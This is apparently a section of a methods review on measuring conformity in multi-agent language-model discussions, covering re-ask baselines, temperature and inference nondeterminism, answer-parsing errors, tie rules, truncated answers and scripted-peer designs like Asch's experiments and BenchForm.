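$$h = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\mu}, \qquad b = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1-\mu}, \qquad h + b = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

When an agent answers the same questions twice independently, $h$ is the share of its right answers that become wrong, and $b$ is the share of its wrong answers that become right. An agent that is right 70% of the time on every question has $h$ = 30% and $b$ = 70%. An agent that is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half has the same accuracy, but its $h$ is 17% and its $b$ is 40%. Accuracy alone does not determine how many flips to expect from sampling, so an experimenter has to measure the baseline.

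### Regression to the mean on disagreement questions

Many experiments let agents discuss only the questions on which their first answers differ. This saves money, but it also selects the questions with the least stable answers. In an invented example, five copies of one model answer 100 questions.

| Number of questions | Chance of the right answer | Chance that two answers differ | Chance that five copies disagree | Expected disagreement questions |
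|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 30 | 95% | 9.5% | 22.6% | 6.8 |
| 20 | 70% | 46% | 83.2% | 16.6 |

The 20 hard questions have the same probabilities as in the first example, and each of the 30 easier ones has a single wrong option. Over all 100 questions, a fresh answer differs from the first one 12% of the time. On the disagreement questions, it differs 42% of the time. The model is the same in both cases, so the rates differ only because of the choice of questions.

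Accuracy also rises on the disagreement questions, from an average of 68% for the first answers to 77% for the fresh ones. This is regression to the mean. Selecting for disagreement drops every question that all five copies happened to get right, so the remaining first answers include more than the usual share of unlucky ones, and that bad luck does not carry over to the fresh answers. If the model leaned toward a wrong option on most of these questions, accuracy would fall instead.

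Hao and colleagues found that re-asking their MMLU-Pro disagreement questions with no peers present raised individual accuracy from 36.9% to 42.2%. Reconsidering a question may help GPT-4o, but regression to the mean could account for some or all of the gain. Re-asking the unanimous questions too would help separate these explanations. If the answers were only being resampled, some unanimous right answers would turn wrong, and the losses would cancel the gains.

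The selection is stricter in smaller groups, because a question that splits three copies is on average less stable than one that splits eleven. In the invented set, the expected flip rate on disagreement questions falls from 50% with three copies to 34% with eleven. Hao and colleagues re-asked agents without showing them their peers' answers, and the flip rate on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question selection from GPQA, fell from 42.2% with three agents to 38.5% with eleven. This drop is small and not perfectly steady, but it is in the expected direction.

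### How often GPT-4o changes its answer when asked again

An agent in a discussion normally sees its own earlier answer, so its next answer isn't an independent sample. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o both with and without an earlier answer in view, on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. They first asked each question three times in separate calls. The answers differed in 22.4% of pairs, and 62 questions had at least one disagreement. They then showed the model each of the 594 answers, without the reasoning behind it, and asked for an answer again.

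The wording of this second request affected how often answers changed. When the prompt ended with "Please answer this question again", 8.8% of answers changed. When it asked the model to "reconsider" the question, 16.7% changed, a difference of 7.9 points (95% interval 4.4 to 11.6). The prompts differed only in this final instruction.

GPT-4o was thus much more consistent when it could see its earlier answer than when it started afresh, but inviting it to reconsider removed part of that consistency. So there is no single re-ask flip rate to subtract from the flip rate of a discussion. If a discussion prompt invites agents to reconsider, the control prompt needs to do the same, or the experimenter will attribute the effect of the wording to the other agents.

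The re-ask flip rate in the main GPQA-Diamond experiment was higher still, at 39.2%. That experiment covered only the 105 questions on which five copies had disagreed. If every change in the "reconsider" test had fallen on 105 such questions, their flip rate would have been about 31%, so selecting those questions could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The two experiments also used different prompts. When Hao and colleagues paraphrased the prompts of the main experiment, the re-ask flip rate dropped from 39.2% to 34.6%. In a test that shuffled the order of the peers' answers, it was 39.8%. A re-asked agent has no peer answers to shuffle, so the 0.6-point difference probably reflects variation between runs.

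When re-asked their own MMLU-Pro disagreement questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. A raw flip rate of 40% would therefore be far above what re-asking alone produces for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but far below it for Qwen3-Plus.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature changes the baseline by changing the answer probabilities. If the answer were a single letter, setting the temperature to $T$ would replace each probability $p_k$ with one proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1 would become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. The chance that two answers differ would drop from 46% to 17%. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 91% if the most likely option were correct, but would fall if it were wrong. An agent that reasons in writing before it answers does not follow the formula exactly, because temperature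 affects every word of the reasoning, but the tendency is the same.

Hao and colleagues ran their GPQA-Diamond experiment at three temperatures. Their conformity rate covers only answers that stayed the same when the agent was asked again. It is the share of these answers that changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw its peers' choices.

| Temperature | Re-ask flip rate | Conformity rate |
|---|---|---|
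| 0 | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | 25.9% |
| 1.0 | 47.3% | 27.0% |

The extra randomness raises the re-ask flip rate but barely changes the conformity rate, as one would hope from a measure that separates influence from noise.

But the separation is incomplete. Suppose the agent from the first example ignores its peers entirely. It answers, happens to repeat its answer on the re-ask, and then answers a third time with its peers' answers on the page. Its third answer will differ from the first $\sum p_k^2(1-p_k)/\sum p_k^2$ of the time, or 35%. In a group of five that already disagrees, the new answer will often match a peer's, so the experimenter would count most of these changes as conformity. GPT-4o may be much steadier than this imaginary agent once it has repeated an answer, in which case the true noise level is lower, but a single re-ask is not enough to measure how much lower. Hao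 and colleagues list the single re-ask as a limitation for a different reason, which is that it can exclude agents that would have adopted a peer's answer.

The experimenter can estimate the noise by re-asking each question twice without peer answers and using the second re-ask in place of the peer condition when calculating the conformity rate. The result is the rate the method gives when there is no peer influence.

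*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7 in a larger group. At each temperature, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered, read the answers of all nine peers, and answered twice more. The questions came from five difficult MMLU subjects (MMLU-Hard) and from GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school word problems with unusually large numbers. In a separate run, agents revised their answers without seeing any from their peers.

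| | MMLU-Hard, 0.4 | MMLU-Hard, 0.7 | GSM-Hard, 0.4 | GSM-Hard, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents on the most common answer, round 0 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 58.4% | 49.5% |
| Same share, round 2 | 90.1% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Adoption of the most common peer answer | 85.5% | 80.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| Group accuracy after discussion | 60.7% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Group accuracy after re-asking | 66.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 60.7% |

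The higher temperature produced more varied first answers, and discussion removed most of the extra variety, particularly on GSM-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that raising the temperature amplifies conformity, but their results support this only on GSM-Hard, where the adoption rate rose by 3.4 points. On MMLU-Hard it fell by 4.6 points. They suggest that adoption on MMLU-Hard was already near its ceiling at a temperature of 0.4.

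Their adoption rate also includes matches that happen by chance. In a control where the peers' texts were about unrelated problems, Qwen2.5-7B still "adopted" the most common peer answer 25.4% of the time on MMLU-Hard, compared with 1.3% on GSM-Hard. With four answer letters, chance alone would produce a match about 25% of the time. This suggests that the measure counts any match with the most common peer answer, including cases where an agent kept its own answer.

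Temperature also affected the comparison between discussing and re-asking. At 0.4, re-asking beat discussion on MMLU-Hard by six points. At 0.7, discussion was ahead by 1.7 points, mostly because accuracy after re-asking had dropped, and this difference was well within chance (p = 0.597). Two experiments that each tested only one of these temperatures could therefore reach different conclusions about discussion.

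### Too little disagreement at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this noise, but it also removes much of the disagreement that a discussion needs, so Bertalanič and Fortuna avoided it.

Hao and colleagues kept only disagreement questions for discussion, and the number left varied greatly by model. Of 4,900 questions, GPT-4o had 1,048 disagreements, Qwen3-Plus had 337 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 141. Llama-3-8B disagreed on just 67, and on 3 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, so they dropped it from the analysis. Any conformity rate estimated for such a model would rest on a handful of atypical questions.

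Papers often attribute the disagreement between copies to the hardware. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), for example, cites the way graphics processors run many calculations at once. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. If processor cores finished in a random order, the sums inside a language model would vary slightly from one run to the next.

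Horace He tested this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and found it incomplete. Multiplying the same matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. He traced the variation to the size of the batches in which a server processes requests, which depends on how many requests arrive at that moment. The software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result for the same request.

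He then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates one at a time). At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After he replaced the calculations that depended on the batch size with versions that do not, all 1,000 texts were identical.

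At temperature 0, tiny numerical differences change the text only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A long chain of reasoning contains many tokens, though, and one changed token affects everything the model writes after it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes the unreliability that remains at temperature 0 to such changes compounding over tokens and turns. In a discussion, the other agents also receive the changed text.

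Differently worded outputs often contain the same answer, so the rate of distinct outputs can't stand in for a flip rate. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the texts overlapped heavily in wording. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measured answer changes by repeating multiple-choice questions and comparing only the chosen letters, and reported low consistency for small models.

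The disagreement questions in Hao and colleagues' main experiment are therefore largely those where small numerical differences changed GPT-4o's answer, which makes them a poor sample of ordinary questions. They were not equally unstable for every model, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's low re-ask flip rate shows. Small differences can change a model's answer when it answers from scratch, even if it tends to keep an answer it has already given.

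### Controls, repeated runs and honest intervals

A laboratory that runs its own models can remove the variation at temperature 0, but the models run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds for 1,000 requests and the repeatable version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang also accepts a fixed random seed for each request, so an experimenter can repeat a discussion exactly at temperatures above 0. The result still depends on chance, because another seed could have given a different answer. Researchers who use a hosted model don't control the server.

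The most useful remedy is a re-ask control that matches the discussion in everything except the peers' messages. Li and colleagues' follow-up does this by saving the round-0 answers and starting every variant from them, so differences in the first answers cannot create differences between variants. Starting from saved answers also helps with hosted models because, as Li and colleagues warn, results can drift when an experiment is rerun.

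Even with a matched control, one run can mislead. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test on MMLU-Hard at temperature 0.4, discussion scored 63%, 65% and 54% in three runs, an average of 60.7%. Re-asking scored 68%, 64% and 68%. The 54% run accounts for much of the six-point gap between the averages. For a different measure, the flip rate of single agents under eight challenges, Li and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.76 between the first and second measurements, so roughly a quarter of the variation in the scores was noise from one measurement to the next.

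Repeated answers to the same question also provide less information than answers to different questions. All five agents are likely to give unstable answers to a hard question, so counting these as five independent observations makes an estimate look more precise than it is. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the estimate is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the answers were independent. For five agents and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3, so 5,200 answers would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones.

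Hao and colleagues account for correlation between answers to the same question by resampling whole questions. They draw 1,040 questions with replacement from their 1,040 disagreement questions, keep all five agents' answers to each question together, and recompute the conformity rate. They repeat this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Their conformity rate on MMLU-Pro is 29.3%, with an interval of 27.5% to 31.2%. Treating every answer as independent would give about 27.7% to 30.9%, so the correction is modest here. For the 22.4% disagreement between identical calls, the interval that accounts for correlation is 17.8% to 27.1%, about 40% wider than one that treats every pair as independent.

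Bertalanič and Fortuna seem to treat three runs of the same 100 questions as 300 independent questions. They calculate that 100 questions give a margin of error of up to 9.8 points, but they report margins of around 5.6 points for their 100-question experiments, which is what 300 independent questions would give. Their significance test for MMLU-Hard at temperature 0.7 also counts 300 items. Their p-values for the smaller experiments are therefore probably too low, although the largest gap, where Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% after discussion and 48.3% after re-asking on GSM-Hard, would still be significant under a stricter calculation.

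Finally, a paper should give the temperature of each agent, because agents in one group can differ in how often they change answers by chance. In Li and colleagues' panels, the copy at temperature 1.0 should do so more often than the other two, and a researcher analysing influence between pairs could mistake this for being easy to persuade. Some models do not let users set the temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* notes that GPT-5 is one of them. In that case, the researcher can instead report how often identical calls disagree, as long as this is measured question by question. The same paper ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements and got a success rate close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

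## How much do errors in reading the answers distort the results?

Random sampling makes agents change their answers even without peer influence, and errors in the answer parser add apparent changes that no agent made. A control that re-asks agents without showing them peers' messages cancels these errors only if the parser fails equally often with and without those messages. In at least one experiment, the parser failed far more often when agents were reading one another's answers.

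### How one misread answer spreads

A parser can fail to find an answer or record the wrong one. Researchers can count the missing answers, but a wrong answer looks like any other entry in the record. If the explicit "Final Answer" line is missing, the parser that Li and colleagues use falls back on looser and looser signs, ending with the last option letter in the text. Each step leaves fewer texts without an answer but makes wrong answers more likely, because there is weaker evidence that the agent chose that letter.

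The last-letter rule is risky in discussions because agents write about the answers they reject. Suppose that in round 1 of the first worked question, agent 3 keeps the right answer, B, but leaves out the required closing line and ends with "so B explains this better than C". The parser records C, which changes several measures even though the agents' real answers are the same.

| Measure | Correct record | Agent 3 misread |
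|---|---|---|
| Harmful flips, round 0 to 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Answer entropy, round 1 | 0.971 bits | 0.722 bits |
| Harmful flips, round 1 to 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Beneficial flips, round 1 to 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Harmful flips, all three steps pooled | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Harmful flips, round 0 to 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the faulty record, agent 3 joins the majority in round 1 and returns to the right answer in round 2. An experimenter could misread the first change as conformity and the second as evidence that discussion corrects mistakes. The error does not affect the comparison of round 0 with round 3, but only because it fell in a middle round.

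Even a low error rate matters when few answers really change. Suppose 90 of 100 agents are right, 10 are wrong, and none of them changes its answer between two rounds. If the parser misreads 2% of the right answers as wrong in each round, the recorded harmful flip rate is 2%, but the recorded beneficial flip rate is 15%. This is because the 1.8 answers misread in the first round are grouped with only 10 that are actually wrong, and nearly all of the 1.8 are read correctly in the next round, so they are recorded as beneficial flips.

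Error rates of 1% to 5% are normal. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a language model to extract answers, and human checkers found it 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task. If these errors were random, they would make 1% to 5% of unchanged right answers look like harmful flips. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments abandoned 6.9% of their right answers on GSM-Hard.

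Real parsing errors are less random than this. If a model always formats its answers in a way that the parser misreads, the parser may record the same wrong letter in every round, which lowers the model's measured accuracy without adding any flips.

### Errors that a failure count misses

Li and colleagues tested their parser by removing the last-letter rule and recomputing the majorities in 1,620 stored debates. The stricter parser produced both a first and a final majority in only 957 of them. Of those, 55 (5.75%) moved to a different cell of the transition table (preserved, collapse, correction or unrepaired). The collapse label changed in 25 debates and the correction label in 29.

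A rate of 5.75% is large compared with the effect of discussion on some models. In a run of 200 questions, it would be 11 or 12 debates, and the GLM-4.6 run had 11 collapses and corrections combined. A model that follows the format closely would probably have fewer changed cells.

The other 663 debates are a bigger problem, and the 5.75% figure doesn't cover them. Most consist of long responses from Qwen models, and in many the majority probably depended entirely on the last-letter rule. When a model runs out of space in the middle of its reasoning, the last letter may just be an option it was considering. Such misreadings may account for some of the collapses that disappeared when Li and colleagues switched off reasoning and reran the Qwen models whose responses had been truncated, although switching off reasoning also changes how the models answer.

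A study can also have almost no missing answers and still grade many wrongly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end their answers with "Final answer:" on 15 tasks. They graded the answers with regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program searches for. They then compared these grades with those of a large language model, whose grades agreed with human annotations 97.5% of the time on a sample of the data.

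On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching understated Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points. Only 0.5 of these points came from texts without a readable answer, and the other 23.3 came from answers that the program extracted but marked wrong. For instance, an exact comparison would reject "C) 42 metres" if the reference answer is just "C". The same rules changed the scores of the four Gemma-3 models by at most 0.3 points, so Qwen3-32B dropped about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models because of its formatting. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports a similar reversal on MMLU, where Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen3-32B under pattern matching but lost to it when humans or a model did the grading. In a mixed group, such an error would make one agent look weaker than its partners.

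A common remedy is to send a model only the answers that pattern matching can't read. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' test, this raised grading accuracy on multiple-choice tasks from 88.8% to 90.5%, while a small classifier that graded every answer reached 97.7%. The common remedy helps little because most errors are in answers that pattern matching appears to have read successfully.

Numeric answers have the same weakness. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) extracts GSM8K answers with a cascade whose final rule takes the last standalone number in the text, and fewer than 0.1% of outputs were unparseable. But a rule that accepts any number will nearly always find one, so the low failure rate doesn't show that the extracted answers were right. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) notes that a widely available script for multilingual mathematics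 takes the last number and treats a full stop as a decimal point. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but the script would read it as 1. An agent that wrote "1000" in one round and "1.000" in the next would seem to have changed its answer.

### Missing answers and ties

When a parser finds no answer, the experimenter has to decide what to record. Li and colleagues count a missing answer as no change of answer when they challenge single models before a debate, but they drop missing answers from the vote in the debates themselves.

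Counting unreadable replies as non-flips can make models look steadier than they are. Gemma-4-31B's reply to a challenge was unreadable 6.0% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 4.7%. If a model flips in 30 of 100 challenges and six other replies are unreadable, its true flip rate could be from 30% to 36%. When Li and colleagues recoded their newer models' unreadable replies as flips, the rank correlation between a model's flip rate and its collapse rate fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. The ranking of models is therefore fairly reliable, even if the individual flip rates are a few points too low.

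Dropping answers from the vote can change the group's verdict. Suppose two of three agents answer C, which is right, and the third answers A. If the parser can't read one of the C answers, the vote is tied and A wins by the alphabetical rule. If this happens in the last round, the record shows a collapse even though no agent changed its answer.

An alphabetical tie-breaking rule decided about a tenth of the majorities that Li and colleagues audited. It affected the first or final majority in 290 of the 1,620 debates, or about 18%. Some of these ties were real disagreements rather than errors in reading the answers.

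How a study scores ties can also change its conclusion about discussion. In twelve follow-up comparisons, Li and colleagues found that re-asking was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when ties counted as wrong. When they instead gave half credit for a two-way tie that included the right answer, and a third for a three-way tie, re-asking ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Agents that never see each other's answers stay split more often, so counting ties as wrong favours discussion.

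Bertalanič and Fortuna break ties by adding up the agents' confidence scores for each answer rather than by alphabetical order. But in the first round, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3-8B, all the agents reported the same score in more than half of the groups. In those groups, answers with equal votes also have equal total confidence, so the rule cannot break the tie.

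Other studies substitute a random answer when they cannot extract one. *ABCD* (2026) does this when its patterns fail, and describes a similar step in the standard evaluation of MMLU-Pro. Its first pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but on only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. Later patterns catch many of the remaining cases. A few random letters barely change a single accuracy score. In a discussion with ten options, though, nine out of ten random letters would differ from the agent's previous answer, and each would count as a flip.

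Excluding the whole question avoids invented answers but changes the sample. In Shu's experiment, it left a sample in which easy programs were over-represented.

### Answers cut off by the length limit

Missing answers distort the results most when one condition produces more of them than another. Bertalanič and Fortuna ask each agent for a rationale, then a line beginning "FINAL:", then a confidence score, so an agent that uses up its token limit on the rationale never states its answer. In a pilot run on MMLU-Hard with a 350-token limit, the share of Ministral-3-8B's answers that the parser could not read grew as follows.

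| What agents saw in rounds 1 and 2 | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers to the same question | 15.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| Peers' texts about unrelated problems | 15.4% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Only their own previous answer | 15.4% | 25.2% | 30.3% |

Most of the apparent harm from discussion in Bertalanič and Fortuna's results came from the length limit. Under the original limit, a group of ten had fewer than two readable answers on average after two rounds of discussion. The group was right on 40.7% of questions after discussion and 67.0% after re-asking. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every answer became readable and the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3 (62.0% after discussion and 65.3% after re-asking).

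The measured conformity changed even more. The share of agents adopting the most common peer answer was 19.5% under the short limit and 80.5% under the long one. With about four in five final answers unreadable, the record had little room for a higher rate. A researcher who ran only the short version would have called Ministral-3-8B by far the most independent of the three models. (Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the 80.5% as the highest rate of any model in their study, but their own figure for Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions is 85.5%.)

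They argue that the format failures and the conformity both come from the model's inability to resist or efficiently use what its peers write. The table supports part of this, since peers' messages led to more truncated answers than re-asking did. But it doesn't show that a model that writes longer texts is also easier to persuade.

Missing answers cannot explain their largest gap, which was on GSM-Hard, where the limit stayed at 350 tokens. Ministral-3-8B scored far lower there after discussion than after re-asking, but at most 0.9% of answers were unreadable in any condition. The count of unreadable answers does not rule out misread numbers.

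Reasoning models make this problem more common because they write so much before they answer. In Li and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4-mini on 200 questions, 0% of answers were missing at low reasoning effort, 2.5% at medium and 7.6% at high. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, 13.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses were cut off before the reasoning finished, both in discussion and when agents revised alone. This exceeded the 5% maximum that Li and colleagues had set beforehand, so they excluded those runs and doubled the token limit for the follow-up.

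### Shared preferences for a letter

Agents can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of the answers. Language models tend to favour certain option letters, such as A or C, and copies of one model share the same preference. Several unsure copies may therefore all answer C without having read each other's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna randomise the order of the options so that high agreement does not merely reflect a preference learned in training.

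If all agents see the same shuffled order, they still share the preference for C on that question. Shuffling only ensures that C is not systematically the right answer or a particular kind of wrong one. Giving every agent its own order would spread the preference over different options. The messages would then have to quote the option's text, because the same letter could stand for different options, and the parser would have to match each letter to its option before anyone could count flips.

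### Matching free-text answers

Open-ended questions avoid option letters but need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Exact matching often fails. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", where a model might write "the FBI" or "F.B.I." If five agents agreed but wrote the name in five different ways, exact matching would record five answers and an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five agents, instead of the true value of zero.

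One alternative is to have a model judge grade each agent's answer as right or wrong, given the question and the reference answer. These grades are enough to count harmful and beneficial flips, collapses and corrections, but not to measure agreement, because two different wrong answers get the same grade.

Researchers use semantic clustering to group answers by meaning. A program compares the answers in pairs, typically by asking a model whether each one implies the other, and groups those that match. Five agents and four rounds give 20 answers and 190 possible pairs per question, so even rare errors add up. The judgements may also be inconsistent. If the model matches "New York" with both "New York City" and "New York State" but not those two with each other, the number of groups can depend on which pair the program compares first.

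Published checks of model judges mostly find that they agree with humans around 85% to 95% of the time. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another on 86.0%, while the raters agreed with each other on 95.7%. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a panel of five judges matched human evaluation on 184 of 200 answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports less than 6% disagreement in 100 samples. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judges without a reference answer align poorly with human grading.

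The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. For the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge agreed with humans on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 10.8% that humans accepted, partly because it marked correct but incomplete answers wrong, and accepted another 0.9% that humans rejected. In a discussion, an agent might give a short correct answer in round 0 and add detail in round 1 after reading its peers' answers. A judge this strict could record a beneficial flip even though the agent was right both times.

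The choice of matching rule can change which condition looks better. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), model judges looked for marked errors in texts, with or without access to the source document. A generous rule, in which a small language model decided whether a complaint identified the marked passage, credited judges with finding 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. A strict rule that counted overlap with quoted text gave 95% and 92%. Judges without the source quoted heavily, so the strict rule gave them credit even when they had not located the error. Agents in a discussion also quote each other, so an overlap rule could count a quotation as agreement.

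### What a study should publish

The most useful figure is the number of unreadable answers in each round and condition, including the re-ask control. A single overall rate would have hidden much of what happened to Ministral-3-8B. The study should state how it treats missing answers and recompute its main results under the opposite assumption, as Li and colleagues did when they recoded missing replies as flips.

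A paper should report its tie rule and how many votes the rule decided. It should also report the results under a strict parser that accepts only the requested format, and how many debates that parser could label. If a difference between discussion and re-asking disappears under the strict parser, the difference may come from formatting.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) labels every scored answer with the method that decided it (a pattern, a model judge or a fallback judge) and leaves unreadable answers out of the accuracy figure instead of counting them as wrong. Both practices are worth copying, and the labels would let a researcher check whether flips are more common when the parser switches methods between rounds.

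Someone should read a sample of the texts to check the extracted answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses by hand and reports 98.7% successful extraction and 0.9% false positives. A smaller check gives less assurance. If it finds no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The sample should include texts from every round and condition, because texts written after agents have read their peers' responses are most likely to mention several answers.

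## How is conformity measured when the other agents are scripted?

In a live discussion, an agent tends to face a wrong majority on hard questions, where it might have changed its answer anyway. Experimenters can separate the influence of the majority from the difficulty of the question by writing the other agents' answers themselves. The model under test answers a question alone, then reads the prepared answers and answers again. The experimenter decides how many peers there are and which option they choose, so two runs can differ only in the script.

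The design comes from Asch's line-judgement experiments, in which only one person in each group was a real subject and the others gave answers Asch had arranged beforehand. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives his subjects' error rates as 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and reports that the effect reached its full size with three. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, report that a single ally who gave the right answer cut the error rate from about 32% to 5.5%.

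### Asch's design with a language model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, put the model last in a scripted dialogue. With $p$ participants, the first $p-1$ all give the same wrong answer $c$, and the model answers as participant $p$. On factual questions, they used only the set $S$ of questions that the model had answered correctly alone. If $a_q$ is the model's first answer to question $q$ and $\hat a_q$ its answer in the dialogue, the conformity level and the resistance level are

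$$CL_p = \frac{|\{q \in S : \hat a_q = c_q\}|}{|S|}, \qquad RL_p = \frac{|\{q \in S : \hat a_q = a_q\}|}{|S|}.$$

The harmful flip rate is $1 - RL_p$. It is usually larger than $CL_p$, because some flips go to a third answer that no participant gave. Flips caused by instability would tend to spread over several wrong answers, while flips caused by the script should go to $c$.

Zhu and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at temperature 0. Repeating a question at that setting would give almost the same answer, so a useful control has to change the prompt without favoring one answer. In their control, the scripted participants answered at random. Adding them barely affected Llama-3-8B's accuracy on exam questions, while adding unanimous participants lowered it considerably. Lengthening the prompt with other participants' answers was therefore not enough to cause the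 drop.

All four models conformed to some degree, and generally more as the number of participants rose from two to ten. Llama-3-8B conformed most in the subjects it was worst at (the correlation between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects was −0.777). Models also put a higher probability on their first answers to questions where they never conformed. Uncertain answers are the most likely to change on a second try, so a scripted majority has the largest effect on answers that were least stable to begin with.

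### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested eleven models on *BenchForm*, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions that they built from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* describes five ways of presenting the questions. In all but the baseline, six scripted agents speak before the model does.

| Protocol | Earlier questions shown in the prompt | Question the model has to answer |
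|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | No other agents |
| Correct Guidance | None | All six give the right answer |
| Wrong Guidance | None | All six give the same wrong answer |
| Trust | All six were right | All six give the same wrong answer |
| Doubt | All six were wrong | All six give the right answer |

Write $Q^P_{+}$ for the questions that the model answers correctly under protocol $P$ and $Q^P_{-}$ for those it gets wrong. With $R$ for Raw, $T$ for Trust, $D$ for Doubt and $C$ for Correct Guidance, the conformity rate for Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt is

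$$CR^P = \frac{|Q^R_{+} \cap Q^P_{-}|}{|Q^R_{+}|}.$$

For Correct Guidance it is the share of wrong answers that become right, $CR^C = |Q^R_{-} \cap Q^C_{+}| / |Q^R_{-}|$. The independence rate is the share of right answers that survive both of the protocols with a history:

$$IR = \frac{|Q^R_{+} \cap Q^T_{+} \cap Q^D_{+}|}{|Q^R_{+}|}.$$

The first formula is the same as the harmful flip rate $h$, and $CR^C$ is the same as the beneficial flip rate $b$. Neither requires the new answer to match the scripted one, and neither subtracts the changes that would have happened without peers. Hao and colleagues' conformity rate, from the earlier discussion of temperature, requires the new answer to match and the original answer to have stayed the same when the model was asked again. Noise under either protocol lowers the independence rate. If a model lost 10% of its right answers by chance under each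 of the two protocols, independently, its independence rate would be 81% even without any influence.

The name fits Doubt particularly badly. There the six agents give the right answer, so a model that goes from right to wrong has moved away from the group. The Doubt rate is the highest of the three misleading protocols for most models:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
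| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to doubt their peers more readily than to trust them. The Doubt column shows that a history of wrong answers can make a model discard a correct one, but it should not be averaged with the other two columns as a measure of conformity.

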